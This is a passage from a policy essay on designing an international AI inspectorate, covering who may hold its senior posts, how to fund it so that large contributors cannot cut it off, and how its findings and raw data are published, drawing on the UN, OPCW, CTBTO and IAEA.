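The WTO is an exception to the pattern Kleine describes. Its members tacitly agree that nobody should chair a committee on a subject in which their own country has a strong interest. Australia and Switzerland, for example, would not chair the committee on agriculture. Kleine suggests this is because the WTO deals with fewer subjects than the EU, so states have less to exchange, and because its secretariat has little discretion worth controlling.

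An AI inspectorate would have a narrow subject, like the WTO, but its staff would have more discretion because they would decide where to look and what to write. The United States and China would therefore have good reason to trade posts even while they disagreed about almost everything else. Kleine's argument implies that rivalry between member states may give an inspectorate's officials less freedom than political scientists have often assumed, because two rivals can each take a division and leave the other's alone without agreeing to suppress any particular finding.

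### An American deputy in the Iraq inspections

The UN Special Commission searched for Iraq's banned weapons in the 1990s. A Swede and then an Australian led it, but its deputy head, Charles Duelfer, was a former US State Department official. Press reports later alleged that American intelligence had used the commission as cover for spying, including on Iraqi military communications, and that Duelfer was the main go-between.

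Scott Ritter, a former inspector, also claimed that Duelfer arranged a meeting with the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) about letting Israel interpret the commission's spy-plane images. Ritter became a prominent critic of American policy on Iraq, so his account needs some caution. But even an unproven allegation like this gives an inspected government a respectable reason to keep inspectors out.

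The alleged abuse was using the commission's access for other purposes, not burying a finding, since Washington wanted Iraq's weapons exposed. Beijing would have the same suspicion of an American in charge of an AI inspectorate's chip records because of US export controls. Washington would have similar worries about a Chinese official with access to American sites.

### What reserved posts are worth to the other members

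The UN's experience gives only limited support to the usual defence of reserved posts, which is that a great power has more reason to stay in an organisation if it has a senior official there. Americans have run the UN's political department since 2007, yet The Straits Times reports that the United States has pulled out of dozens of UN agencies and cut its contributions. It might have left even more agencies without the post, but holding it clearly did not make the United States a dependable member.

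Reserved posts also assure a government that an international body will not surprise it. A Chinese official who has followed an analysis from the start can tell Beijing that nobody invented the evidence, and Beijing may then be less likely to leave the body in anger. An official whom Washington trusts may also settle a visa dispute with a phone call.

These benefits are real, but inspections depend partly on surprise. An official who learns of a data centre inspection ten days ahead can warn the operators, giving them time to delete records. The short comment period suggested earlier for advisory deputies can give a government much of the same assurance without control over any part of the investigation.

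Reserving a post for a country also tends to give its government a say in who fills it. Among more than 1,600 senior UN appointments between 1950 and 2022, powerful states with populist governments were more likely to place underqualified people. Smaller states showed no such pattern, perhaps because they could not risk wasting a post.

Division chiefs can also influence whom the organisation hires. In 25 UN-system agencies between 1996 and 2022, a country's share of the staff rose significantly when one of its nationals was in charge. That finding is about agency heads, but a division chief who selects analysts could have a similar effect on the division, and it might last after the chief has left.

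### Which posts an AI inspectorate could trade

The September draft would give the secretariat seven divisions, including ones for chip tracking, checks on how chips are used, legal affairs and finance. Its article on the institution does not restrict who may run them. The head could also create new divisions, so a government that failed to get the top post in an existing one could ask for another, much as Russia is widely thought to have gained the UN's counter-terrorism office.

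The posts differ in how much damage an official could do and whether anyone could repair it.

| Post | What an American or Chinese chief could do for the home government | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection planning | Warn a site before a visit, or keep it off the list | Bar both nationalities |
| Chip tracking | Pass on the rival's records, or overlook a missing shipment at home | Bar both nationalities |
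| Analysis | Choose the analysts and soften the first draft | Bar both nationalities |
| Legal affairs | Delay a finding with objections about confidentiality | Bar both from findings, allow other legal work |
| Finance | Hold up money for a particular visit | Allow, with inspection money outside the chief's control |
| Training and technical help | Favour friendly countries | Allow |

Inspection planning is the most sensitive of the three barred posts because people warned of an inspection can permanently destroy evidence. Biased analysis is easier to correct, provided that the original measurements survive and a second laboratory can examine them. If the founders had to concede one of the three posts to get both powers to join, analysis would be the least dangerous. They would then also have to give other members the raw data so that any bias could be corrected.

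The chip-tracking chief would mainly be tempted to pass information on. The inspectorate could limit what this official sees by keeping ownership records and exact locations in separate divisions. But this would slow the search for a missing shipment, which depends on comparing the two sets of records.

Legal affairs could be split into two offices. The first, headed by a lawyer who is neither American nor Chinese, would review findings and the rights of the inspected state. The second would handle contracts, staff rules and leases, and its chief could be American or Chinese. Confidentiality disputes would go to the first office even when they arose from a contract, because otherwise the second office would soon gain a veto over reports.

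The finance and training posts are the best candidates for a trade because they probably match the two powers' interests. If the United States became the largest contributor, it would want to watch the spending, much as Germany and Britain did in the EU. China wants the UN's AI panel to help countries build their AI capacity, so it might value the training post. Neither post would let the power holding it see findings early. But both powers might consider the offer too modest, and a government that joined mainly to protect its own secrets would have little interest in running courses for regulators.

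### How to keep a bar from failing

The treaty could close sensitive posts to nationals of any state with more than 10% of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. By the UN panel's estimates, only the United States and China exceed that share today, so the treaty would not have to name them. The rule would also cover any other country that later passed 10%. Officials from countries below the threshold would only have to stay out of cases about their own countries.

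The main drawback of barring American and Chinese nationals from senior posts would be the loss of expertise, since most frontier developers are in those two countries. The inspectorate could still hire American and Chinese engineers as inspectors and analysts, and assign both to the same case so that each could observe the other. They would not choose which sites to inspect or control the final draft.

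China might object that posts closed to Americans would go to nationals of American allies, and the UN's staffing history partly supports this. Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together held 41% of senior Secretariat posts in 1965 and 45% in 2005, while their share of the world's population fell from 18% to 13%. As Americans lost posts, nationals of countries that had been close US allies in 1950 mostly gained them. Those allies have voted with the United States less often in the General Assembly since the 1980s, so their officials are not simply substitutes for American ones. But China would still have reason to object if a Briton and a Canadian held the senior posts in inspection planning and analysis.

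A treaty could therefore require the chiefs of inspection planning, chip tracking and analysis to come from different regions, and require each chief's successor to come from a different country. It could also limit each chief, like the head, to a single term. Carver credits the idea of single terms to the UN reformers Brian Urquhart and Erskine Childers.

These rules need to be in the treaty itself, without the words "as a general rule". Carver proposes that the Secretary-General promptly explain every exception in public. Explanations would not be enough for an inspectorate, because its head may owe her own appointment to the power that benefits from the exception. A forbidden appointment should be void from the start, so the official has no authority to sign or open anything.

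Governments may still get around the bar. When the European Commission limited the size of commissioners' private offices and required several nationalities in each, commissioners turned to personal advisers who were not official members. Kleine quotes one generous count in which most offices still had at least 17 people. The inspectorate's bar should therefore also cover acting chiefs, special advisers and officials on loan from governments, and only people named on a published list should have access to the files.

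## Financing that a large contributor cannot cut off

An inspectorate would probably fund its flights, laboratories and salaries through assessed contributions, the shares of a budget that member states must legally pay. The UN bases these shares mainly on the size of each country's economy. For 2026, the United States owes 22% of the UN's regular budget, China 20% and Japan, the third-largest contributor, 6.9%. If an inspectorate copied this scale, the United States and China together could withhold 42% of its money without casting a vote or mentioning a finding.

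### Unpaid and late contributions

The United States paid nothing towards the UN's regular budget in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *Why is UN warning of 'imminent financial collapse'?* (2026). By the end of that year, members owed a record $1.57 billion, more than double the amount a year earlier, with most of it owed by the United States. Washington paid $725 million in September 2026. At the end of that month, it still owed $1.31 billion to the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, according to Legis1's *US Arrears to the UN Reach $4.26 Billion Amid Funding Cuts* (2026), which cites a congressional study.

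China pays in full but often late. Contributions fall due early in the year, but China settled its 2025 dues on 29 October 2025 and owed $429 million on 30 April 2026, according to the United Nations' *Member States Must Pay Assessed Contributions in Full, on Time* (2026). Non-payment is far more dangerous than late payment, as a UN official told The National (2026), but an inspectorate with little in reserve might have to cancel its spring inspections while it waited for money due in February. A late payer can also read most of a year's findings before it pays, though there is no evidence that China delays for this reason.

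The UN has cut its spending in response. Its 2026 budget of $3.45 billion is about 7% smaller than its 2025 budget, and the Secretariat has lost 3,116 posts, according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres warned that efficiency cannot make up for unstable funding. A smaller budget reduces the dues of a state that pays nothing, but it does not get those dues paid.

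The OPCW's difficulties are a closer guide for an AI inspectorate because its staff carry out inspections. In November 2026 its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget (Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). By October the United States had paid only 20% of the €17 million it owed for the year, according to a weapons expert quoted in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). The unpaid €13.6 million would explain about two-thirds of the shortfall.

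The OPCW had already spent an €8 million reserve, about five weeks of its normal budget. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reports that Dallafior asked every division to pause operational activities from 1 December. The pause covers deployments to Syria, where inspectors and the new authorities have found large quantities of undeclared chemical weapons. According to El Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026), Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000 in November, but both tied the money to particular funds, so it cannot fill the gap in the general budget.

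None of these accounts links the missing American money to an OPCW finding. Washington may have had other priorities, and it has fallen behind on payments to many organisations at once. But a government that wanted to stop an inspection could do so by withholding money, and this would also look like neglect.

A state that leaves an organisation does more lasting damage than one that withholds its dues, because it stops owing new contributions. The United States left the World Health Organization (WHO) in January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice, without paying its dues for 2024 and 2025. It had been the largest donor, and most of its contributions were voluntary. In May 2025 the WHO's members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than the $5.3 billion first proposed, even though they raised assessed contributions by 20%. The year's notice gave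 members time to plan, but the United States still did not pay its dues for that year.

### What the AI drafts provide

In the September draft from If Anyone Builds It, every party pays a share derived from the UN scale, between a floor and a ceiling that the executive council sets. The council recommends a budget and the conference of all parties adopts it. Parties can also donate money for purposes such as AI safety research, training and shared test facilities. Inspections are not among these purposes, so a rich government apparently could not pay for extra visits to its rival's data centres.

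The ceiling could greatly reduce the inspectorate's dependence on the two powers, but the draft gives no figure for it. The council would set the figure by simple majority, so eight of its 15 members could later raise it or remove its effect. The article on the institution also has no penalty for a party that does not pay.

Under the November draft by Scher and colleagues, only council members pay, which at first means the United States and China. The council sets their shares and adopts the budget by consensus. If the two countries split the cost in proportion to their UN dues, the United States would pay about 52% and China 48%. Either country could withhold its share, which is roughly half of the technical body's income, or refuse to approve the next budget.

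If the inspectorate closed, the United States and China would still have evidence from their own inspectors, so the other parties would lose far more. A clause that automatically renewed the previous year's budget, adjusted for inflation, would at least stop either country from ending the funding by refusing to agree to a new budget.

### Lower shares and penalties for arrears

The treaty could limit any one state's share to, say, 15%. The United States and China would then pay 30% between them, instead of the 42% they would pay on the UN scale. Each of the other states would owe about a fifth more, e.g., Japan's share would rise from 6.9% to 8.3%. These states might reasonably object, since most of the data centres that need inspecting would be American or Chinese.

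A limit on each state's share might still help with the US Congress. The UN assesses the United States at 26.15% of the peacekeeping budget, but in 1994 Congress capped US payments at 25%. Legis1 reports that this gap has added to the arrears. An inspectorate should therefore find out what share the largest contributors' legislatures will accept before the treaty fixes one.

A lower share reduces what a state can withhold, but it gives the state no reason to pay. To encourage payment, the UN Charter suspends a member's vote in the General Assembly once its arrears reach two years' contributions. Venezuela, which owes about $38 million to the regular budget, has lost its vote, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (2026).

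A large debtor can keep its vote in the UN General Assembly by paying just enough to hold its debt below the limit. In April 2026 the United States owed the regular budget $2.04 billion, more than its combined dues of about $1.59 billion for 2025 and 2026. The September payment brought the debt below that figure. The UN also counts other debts toward the limit, including peacekeeping, so these numbers do not show whether the payment saved the American vote. Even without that vote, the United States would have kept its veto in the Security Council.

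The United States has not paid its contributions to the ILO, the UN's labour agency, for 2024, 2025 or 2026, yet it still sits on the governing body. Because of the debt, however, Director-General Gilbert Houngbo has left vacant a deputy director-general post that traditionally goes to an American, as El Financiero's *Organización Internacional del Trabajo ‘ventila’ a EU y le exige liquidar adeudos* (2026) reports. He said the custom existed because the United States was by far the largest contributor, which it currently is not. He expected to decide on the post within about a month if the money did not arrive.

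An inspectorate could combine the two penalties. A state that was six months behind on its contributions would lose its vote on the council as well as in the plenary, and its nationals could not take up new senior posts until it paid. Six months is short enough for the penalties to take effect during a single dispute. A power that lost its vote might leave the agreement or refuse to admit inspectors, so the penalties are more useful against a state that wants to keep its influence without paying than against one that no longer values the agreement.

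### Money collected before a dispute

Members could pay several years ahead. If they paid three years ahead, a contribution made in 2030 would fund inspections in 2033. If a finding angered Washington in 2030 and the United States stopped paying, the inspectorate would keep its full income until the end of 2032. A new administration might have taken office by then, and the other members would have had almost three years to find replacement money.

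The main obstacle to collecting contributions three years in advance is the first-year cost. On a yearly budget of $200 million, an American share of 22% is $44 million, but in the first year the United States would owe $176 million to cover that year and the next three. Congress usually approves spending one year at a time and might refuse. The treaty should also rule out refunds, because a government leaving the agreement would otherwise ask for its advance back when the inspectorate most needed it.

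A reserve fund is easier to start but runs out sooner. A reserve of 25% of the yearly budget could cover three months without any other income, compared with five weeks for the OPCW's. The head should be able to use it as soon as a payment is 60 days late, without asking a council on which the debtor sits. Members would have to refill it afterwards, so states that had paid on time would pay again for those that had not.

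Poor accounting rules can drain a reserve further. Until this year, the UN had to credit unspent money to its members even if the money had never arrived. When a large contributor withheld its dues, the UN cut spending to save cash, and the cut appeared in the accounts as unspent money. The UN then had to credit that money against members' next contributions, including those of members that had not paid, and it began the following year with even less cash.

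On 30 June 2026 the General Assembly approved a four-year trial of a new rule, under which the UN returns unspent money to member states only if it actually has the cash. Without the change, it would have given back $420 million in January 2027, about 13% of its regular budget assessments, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). The UN's controller called the change a big improvement but not a solution. An inspectorate should have the new rule from the start.

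The inspectorate should also carry late payments forward automatically. The OPCW (2025) explains that most of the "cash surplus" in its accounts has come from contributions that arrived too late to spend in the year they were meant for. A state could therefore prevent a year's inspections by paying late, even if it eventually paid everything it owed.

An endowment would remove the need for yearly contributions. If it could safely pay out 4% a year, an annual budget of $200 million would require $5 billion. Under the UN scale of assessments, the United States and China would have to provide $2.1 billion of that before seeing any reports. A smaller endowment could be reserved for the most sensitive work; $1.25 billion, for example, would yield $50 million a year.

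An endowment is also the largest single target for sanctions like those on the ICC, and it offers little protection against a government that can freeze it. An inspectorate would therefore need to divide its investments among several countries and currencies, with enough outside the American financial system to pay its staff for at least a year, though this might reduce its returns.

### Fees and levies

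WIPO, the UN's patent and trademark agency, gets more than 90% of its income from the fees companies and inventors pay to file international applications. A government that stopped its companies from paying would mainly harm those companies, which would lose an easy way to seek protection in many countries. WIPO therefore depends much less on governments' yearly budget decisions than the UN does.

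An AI inspectorate could similarly charge developers a fee for the approvals that the November draft requires before large training runs. Inspectors would not examine an application until the developer had paid. A government could forbid its companies to pay, but then they could not legally carry out the runs.

Fees would create a new conflict of interest, because an inspectorate that depended on them would earn more if it approved runs easily and encouraged developers to come back. Charging the same fee for refused and approved applications would only partly help, since developers who expected to be refused would stop applying. Fee income could also fall sharply if the agreement succeeded in reducing the number of large runs.

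The treaty could instead require each inspected state to pay for its own inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries that declare chemical weapons normally pay for inspectors to verify the destruction of their stocks. For AI, this would make the inspectorate more dependent on the United States and China. If states paid in proportion to their computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, the two powers could withhold about 90% of the budget instead of 42%.

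A levy on AI chips would collect the money before a chip reaches a data centre. Most of the world's AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, so the inspectorate would need to deal with only a few manufacturers. Each chip could receive its registration number after the manufacturer paid. Unregistered chips would be illegal in any participating country, so buyers would have a reason to make sure the manufacturer had paid.

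The charge on each chip could be very small. If manufacturers made five million chips a year, a charge of $40 each would raise $200 million. It would add about 0.13% to the price of an Nvidia H100, which cost roughly $31,000 in 2025. Companies can bear much larger charges when they have to. In December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would take 25% of Nvidia's revenue from selling H200 chips to China. That money was for the American government, which might not want to share this source of revenue with an international inspectorate.

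China increasingly makes its own AI chips, so its factories would have to pay the levy too. If inspectors could not check how many chips those factories produced, American companies would suspect that they were financing inspections of Chinese rivals that contributed almost nothing. The levy therefore depends on the same production records that the inspectorate uses to track chips. Its income would also change with chip sales, which a strict agreement might reduce. The council could adjust the levy each year under a fixed formula and put any surplus into the reserve.

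### How long the money would last

The figures in this example are illustrative. An inspectorate spends $200 million a year, or about $16.7 million a month. The United States and China withhold their entire contributions, and everyone else pays on time. The table shows how many months the inspectorate could keep working at full strength.

| Funding | Both withhold: first year | Both withhold: second year | US alone withholds: first year | US alone withholds: second year |
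|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN shares (22% and 20%), no reserve | 7.0 | 7.0 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| UN shares with a 25% reserve | 10.0 | 7.0 | 12 | 9.7 |
| 15% cap per state, no reserve | 8.4 | 8.4 | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| 15% cap with a 25% reserve | 11.4 | 8.4 | 12 | 11.4 |
| Chip levy, if companies keep paying | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

The reserve helps more than the cap in the first year, but if the United States and China both withhold their contributions, it is empty by the second. With both the reserve and the cap, the inspectorate could operate for almost two years without American contributions. If both countries withheld for two years, it would be without money for about four months in total.

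Inspections would probably suffer sooner than the table suggests. Suppose salaries, rent and other fixed costs take $130 million of the budget and inspections take $70 million. If contributions follow UN shares and there is no reserve, joint withholding leaves $116 million, which is less than the fixed costs. Capping each country's share at 15% leaves $140 million, so the inspectorate could pay its staff but would have only $10 million for inspections, a seventh of the usual amount. Outsiders might not notice the drop in inspections, because the head could still give speeches and publish an annual report.

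An inspectorate could protect inspections by paying for them from a separate account that no other department may use, funded by a levy of $14 per chip. Members' contributions, set on the UN scale, would cover the remaining $130 million in fixed costs. If the United States and China both withheld their contributions, the inspectorate would receive only about $75 million. It would also need a reserve for fixed costs, since inspectors cannot work for long without salaries or a laboratory.

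Whether the levy can fund the inspectorate for 12 months also depends on companies being free to pay it. If American companies designed 80% of the chips and the US government prohibited them from supporting the inspectorate, a levy meant to raise $200 million would raise only $40 million, enough for about ten weeks. Collecting the levy from the factories would make it harder to block, but the factories also sell to American customers and use American technology. US pressure could therefore cut off a larger share of the inspectorate's income under a levy than under ordinary contributions.

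### Who can cancel each source of money

Every financial device has someone who can repeal it, ignore it or make it useless.

| Device | Easiest way to defeat it | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on shares | The council raises it by majority vote | Put the figure in the treaty |
| Loss of vote | Friendly members grant a waiver | Allow waivers only for states that cannot pay |
| Advance payment | A legislature refuses the next instalment | Keep three years' money in hand |
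| Reserve | The council refuses to release or refill it | Let the head spend it under a fixed rule |
| Endowment | A government freezes the accounts | Use banks in several countries |
| Application fees | A government forbids companies to apply or pay | Make unapproved runs a breach |
| Charge for inspections | The inspected state refuses to pay | Require a deposit |
| Chip levy | A government with power over the companies blocks payment | Collect it in more than one country |

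These safeguards are stronger together because no single decision would stop all the money. An inspectorate might pay its fixed costs from capped contributions and its inspections from a levy, and keep a reserve for both. But these safeguards would not protect an inspectorate that had lost its mandate.

The UN inspectorate in Iraq had about the most secure funding of any such body. From late 1996, Iraq could sell oil under UN sanctions, but buyers paid into an account that the UN controlled, and the inspectors received 0.8% of the revenue. Iraq could not withhold the money after an unwelcome inspection, and no member of the Security Council had to approve a contribution each year. The second inspection commission, UNMOVIC, founded in December 1999, could afford its own staff. Its predecessor had relied heavily on officials on loan from governments, which made it easier to accuse the commission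 of working for those governments.

UNMOVIC's inspectors left Iraq in March 2003, days before the American-led invasion, and never went back. The oil programme that funded the commission ended that November, but the money already collected kept UNMOVIC going for more than three years, even though the United States controlled access to Iraq and had sent its own weapons investigators. UNMOVIC used satellite images to report that equipment it had monitored had disappeared from Iraqi sites. An inspectorate that relied on yearly American contributions might not have lasted long enough to report this.

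On 29 June 2007 the Security Council voted 14 to none, with Russia abstaining, to end UNMOVIC's mandate, and the unspent money went to the Iraqi government. Any permanent member could have vetoed the closure. There was a reasonable case for closing the commission, since the government it was created to inspect had fallen. Even so, its secure income did not prevent the Council from closing it with a single vote.

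The September AI draft has a similar weakness in its budget procedure. The United States and China would need eight partners on the council to remove the head but only six to propose halving her staff, because a budget recommendation takes a simple majority. The conference of all parties would still have to adopt the cut, but the draft's article does not state what majority that requires. A treaty could set a minimum budget for inspections, linked to inflation and the number of declared data centres, and require the votes of two-thirds of all parties to reduce that minimum or close the inspectorate.

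## Automatic publication and equal distribution of data

Secure funding keeps inspectors at work, but their findings are of little use to other members if the head does not release them. A government that cannot cut the budget or dismiss the head can still ask her to delay publication for another month. She can refuse more easily if the treaty already fixes when findings are published and who receives the underlying data.

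### What each rule leaves to the head

Under equal distribution, every member receives the raw data, such as power readings and satellite images, at the same time as the inspectorate's analysts. Under scheduled publication, the inspectorate publishes a technical finding on a fixed date, such as 30 days after inspectors arrive at a site, unless an exception written into the treaty applies. Under discretionary publication, the head chooses whether and when to release a finding.

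Suppose inspectors find 30,000 undeclared chips in the United States. If the head can choose whether to publish, Washington has a reason to press her until she decides, and either decision will look political. Under scheduled publication, the finding is published automatically on day 30, so she would have to break the treaty to suppress it. Under equal distribution, analysts in Beijing and Oslo already have the power readings and would notice if no finding followed. In either case, threatening her would achieve little because she no longer controls the information the government wants suppressed. Letting either of two co-heads publish alone also makes suppression harder, but one of them must still be willing to publish.

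Governments would probably try to influence earlier decisions instead, such as which sites inspectors visit and when an inspection counts as finished. The 30 days should run from the inspectors' arrival, since a government could otherwise keep an inspection open by promising one more document. If the analysis is late, the inspectorate should publish the measurements and say that it has not yet interpreted them.

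Exceptions to automatic publication are the other weak point. A treaty might let the inspectorate withhold only details that would help someone build a dangerous model or would endanger a witness. Neither the head nor the accused state should decide whether an exception applies. A small panel of independent specialists could approve withholding for 30 days at a time, and the inspectorate should always announce when it withholds information.

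Discretion is still useful in an emergency, so the head could be allowed to publish before the fixed date but never after it. The accused state's rival might press her to publish early, but it would gain only a few weeks.

### How the test-ban organisation shares its data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna comes closest to distributing data equally. It runs the monitoring system for a 1996 treaty that bans all nuclear explosions. The treaty has been ratified by 178 states but is not yet in force, because nine of the 44 states that must ratify it have not, including the United States and China. Until it enters into force, states send their data voluntarily.

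The system has 307 working facilities out of a planned 337. Seismometers detect underground explosions, underwater microphones cover the oceans, low-frequency sound sensors cover the atmosphere, and air samplers check for radioactive particles and gases. The host states operate the stations and send the data to a centre in Vienna, where computers match signals from different stations and list the events that probably caused them. Analysts review the list and issue a bulletin. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) reports that about 60% of the bulletin's events start from the automatic list and the rest come from other searches.

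All signatories have equal access to the raw data and the bulletins, so governments without seismologists can use the bulletins and those with seismologists can check them. The treaty leaves it to states to make the final judgment on what an event was, so the organisation's head, Executive Secretary Robert Floyd, does not have to accuse anyone.

The system has worked well for larger explosions. On 6 February 2026, the CTBTO (2026) said that it had detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. It also said that the system can identify nuclear tests equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. But the treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, so a state could break it with a test too small for the system to identify.

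An AI agreement could have a much wider gap of this kind. The November draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s use about 11 kilowatts, too little for any satellite to detect. An inspectorate that reports finding nothing should therefore always state the smallest violation it could have found.

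### The accusation that China tested in 2020

On the same day, 6 February, Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), the United States had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations under the treaty. DiNanno said that China had hidden the test by decoupling, or setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less of the energy shakes the surrounding rock.

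Floyd said in a statement that day that the system "did not detect any event consistent with the characteristics" of a nuclear test explosion, and that more detailed analyses had not changed that finding. On 11 February China's ambassador in Vienna cited the statement in China's defence, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

On 17 February another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the exact time and said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as saying there is "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. The CTBTO (2026) then confirmed that its system had detected two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. Floyd said they were far below the 500-tonne level and that these data alone could not establish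 the cause with confidence.

Floyd's two statements are compatible, but the first was easy to misread as meaning that nothing had happened. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, had searched geological databases and found no seismic event at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* cites Floyd's first statement as further confirmation. Floyd was answering reports of tests in the hundreds of tonnes, though, and the Americans had not yet publicly given a time for the alleged test.

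By 2026, signatories had had access to the Kazakh station's data for more than five years, so nobody could have suppressed them. But Floyd answered journalists at his own discretion, and his wording briefly helped one side. An inspectorate could avoid this by using a fixed form for every statement, with separate entries for what the instruments recorded, what they could have missed and which explanations remain possible.

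### What the data could and could not settle

The data show that the ground shook twice in the region at the time Yeaw gave, but not whether the cause was nuclear, chemical or natural. NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, found the signal independently. The waves were consistent with an explosion, but they were weak, only one station recorded them well, and earthquakes can produce similar patterns. NORSAR said it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

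*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign-policy institute SWP, gives more credence to the American claim, though it also calls the evidence inconclusive. It argues that the two signals fit an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity. But a cavity collapses where the explosion was, and the CTBTO's published positions for the two signals are nearly 60 kilometres apart. Either the positions are very imprecise, which is likely for such weak signals, or the two events were unrelated. The positions are also roughly 100 kilometres from where China held its declared underground tests, although SWP places the event beneath the test site.

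The estimates of the explosion's size depend on a similar assumption. The State Department calculated a size of about 10 tonnes of TNT, assuming a nuclear explosion in direct contact with hard rock. Decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a cavity, can reduce its apparent size in rock by a factor of 20 to 40. SWP therefore infers a real explosion of 200 to 400 tonnes, which would be too large for permitted experiments. This inference holds only if there was a cavity, which is itself part of the accusation. Without a cavity, a chemical explosion of a few tonnes could have produced the same signal, according to Christopher Wright, an independent analyst quoted in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026).

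Ivan Kitov searched the organisation's data from 21 to 23 June 2020 for signals like those of earlier earthquakes and explosions nearby. The official bulletin listed one event in the area over those three days, which he considers too strong to be the alleged test. His method found 30 events, including 12 on 22 June, mostly in places with known mining or natural activity. No analyst had reviewed these results, and he worked without the exact time, so the results do not establish what happened at 09:18. But they show that official bulletins miss many small events, which is a good reason to give members the raw data too.

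Other evidence might settle the question, but the two governments hold it. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, told Science that China's network of seismometers surely has better data, which are largely closed to outsiders. The United States probably has undisclosed intelligence. Christopher Ford, a former American official, says in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications* (2026) that the accusation obviously draws on it. He finds the accusation highly credible, but he helped prepare earlier American reports on Chinese testing and supports small American tests in response. Equal distribution applies only to data that the international body holds, so a powerful state can still know more than everyone else and publish only what suits it.

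The treaty provides for on-site inspections to resolve such disputes, but none can take place until it enters into force, and each would need 30 of the 51 votes on the organisation's planned executive council. Even then, inspectors would have much less to find if the accusation came almost six years late. One of the gases they would look for, argon-37, loses half its radioactivity every 35 days, so almost none would remain. They might find the cavity, but it would not prove that the explosion was nuclear. Computer logs can disappear much faster, so an AI treaty should set a deadline, perhaps 60 days, for requesting an inspection after a suspicion arises.

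Because states make the compliance judgment, the organisation could not settle the dispute. The United States says China broke the ban, China calls the charge groundless, and other governments have to decide which to believe. In September 2026 the two powers were discussing the matter privately, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), which quotes the Wall Street Journal. On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

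These accounts contain no report of either government putting pressure on Floyd. We would expect that if equal distribution protects the head, but it is weak evidence because his findings were too uncertain to threaten anyone. NORSAR's work is more encouraging, because seismologists in a third country could have found the signal even if the United States and China had both wanted it forgotten.

### Gaps in the data from China

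A state can also avoid an unwelcome finding by switching off the sensor. In June 2020 an American compliance report, which Ford quotes, accused China of frequently blocking data from its monitoring stations. A spokeswoman for the organisation gave a less suspicious explanation. She said transmission from the certified stations had stopped in 2018, after testing and certification, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges*. It resumed from all five in August 2019, once the organisation and the Chinese operators had agreed on contracts. She also said there had been virtually no interruption since September 2019, according to Fox Business' *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern*.

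The Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM, 2026) nevertheless says that China was allegedly blocking its seismic data in 2020. The spokeswoman's assurance appears to predate 22 June, so it does not establish whether the stations were transmitting that day. The organisation could answer such questions in advance by automatically publishing a daily record of which stations had sent data.

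A gap in the Chinese data would probably not have mattered much here. China's two main seismic stations are in Lanzhou and Hailar, and the nearer one, Lanzhou, is roughly 1,400 kilometres from the reported positions, about twice as far away as the station in Kazakhstan. But both stations' data reach Vienna through a national centre in Beijing (CTBTO, 2017), so China could easily interrupt the transmission. The CTBTO's *Country Profiles* lists 12 planned facilities in China, only six of which are certified.

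Russia has more openly relied on the system being voluntary. After an explosion at a Russian military test site in August 2019, some nearby radioactivity monitoring stations stopped transmitting. Russia said that handing over their data was "entirely voluntary", according to Hiroshima for Peace.

An AI treaty should therefore make transmission compulsory. Each power meter could send its readings directly to the inspectorate and several members at once, rather than through a national office. The inspectorate also needs evidence from outside the accused state's territory, such as satellite images and the sales records of foreign chip factories. These would reveal much less about a data centre's activity than the Kazakh station revealed about the ground under China.

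### Confidential evidence from inside a facility

The IAEA has the opposite rule because its inspectors go inside nuclear facilities. An inspector in a uranium enrichment plant may learn how the machines work, and publishing the details could help another state build a bomb. The agency's standard agreement with states without nuclear weapons obliges it to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It may give its Board of Governors specific information about a state when its duties require this, but it may not publish even summaries of the nuclear material it monitors unless the Board decides to and the states concerned agree.

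Confidentiality also has drawbacks. Journalists often obtain the IAEA's reports on Iran within hours of the Board receiving them, so the findings become public anyway. Whoever leaks a report chooses which parts to emphasise, and members outside the Board may have to rely on press accounts. The head is also more likely to face pressure over wording, since few people can compare a report with the evidence.

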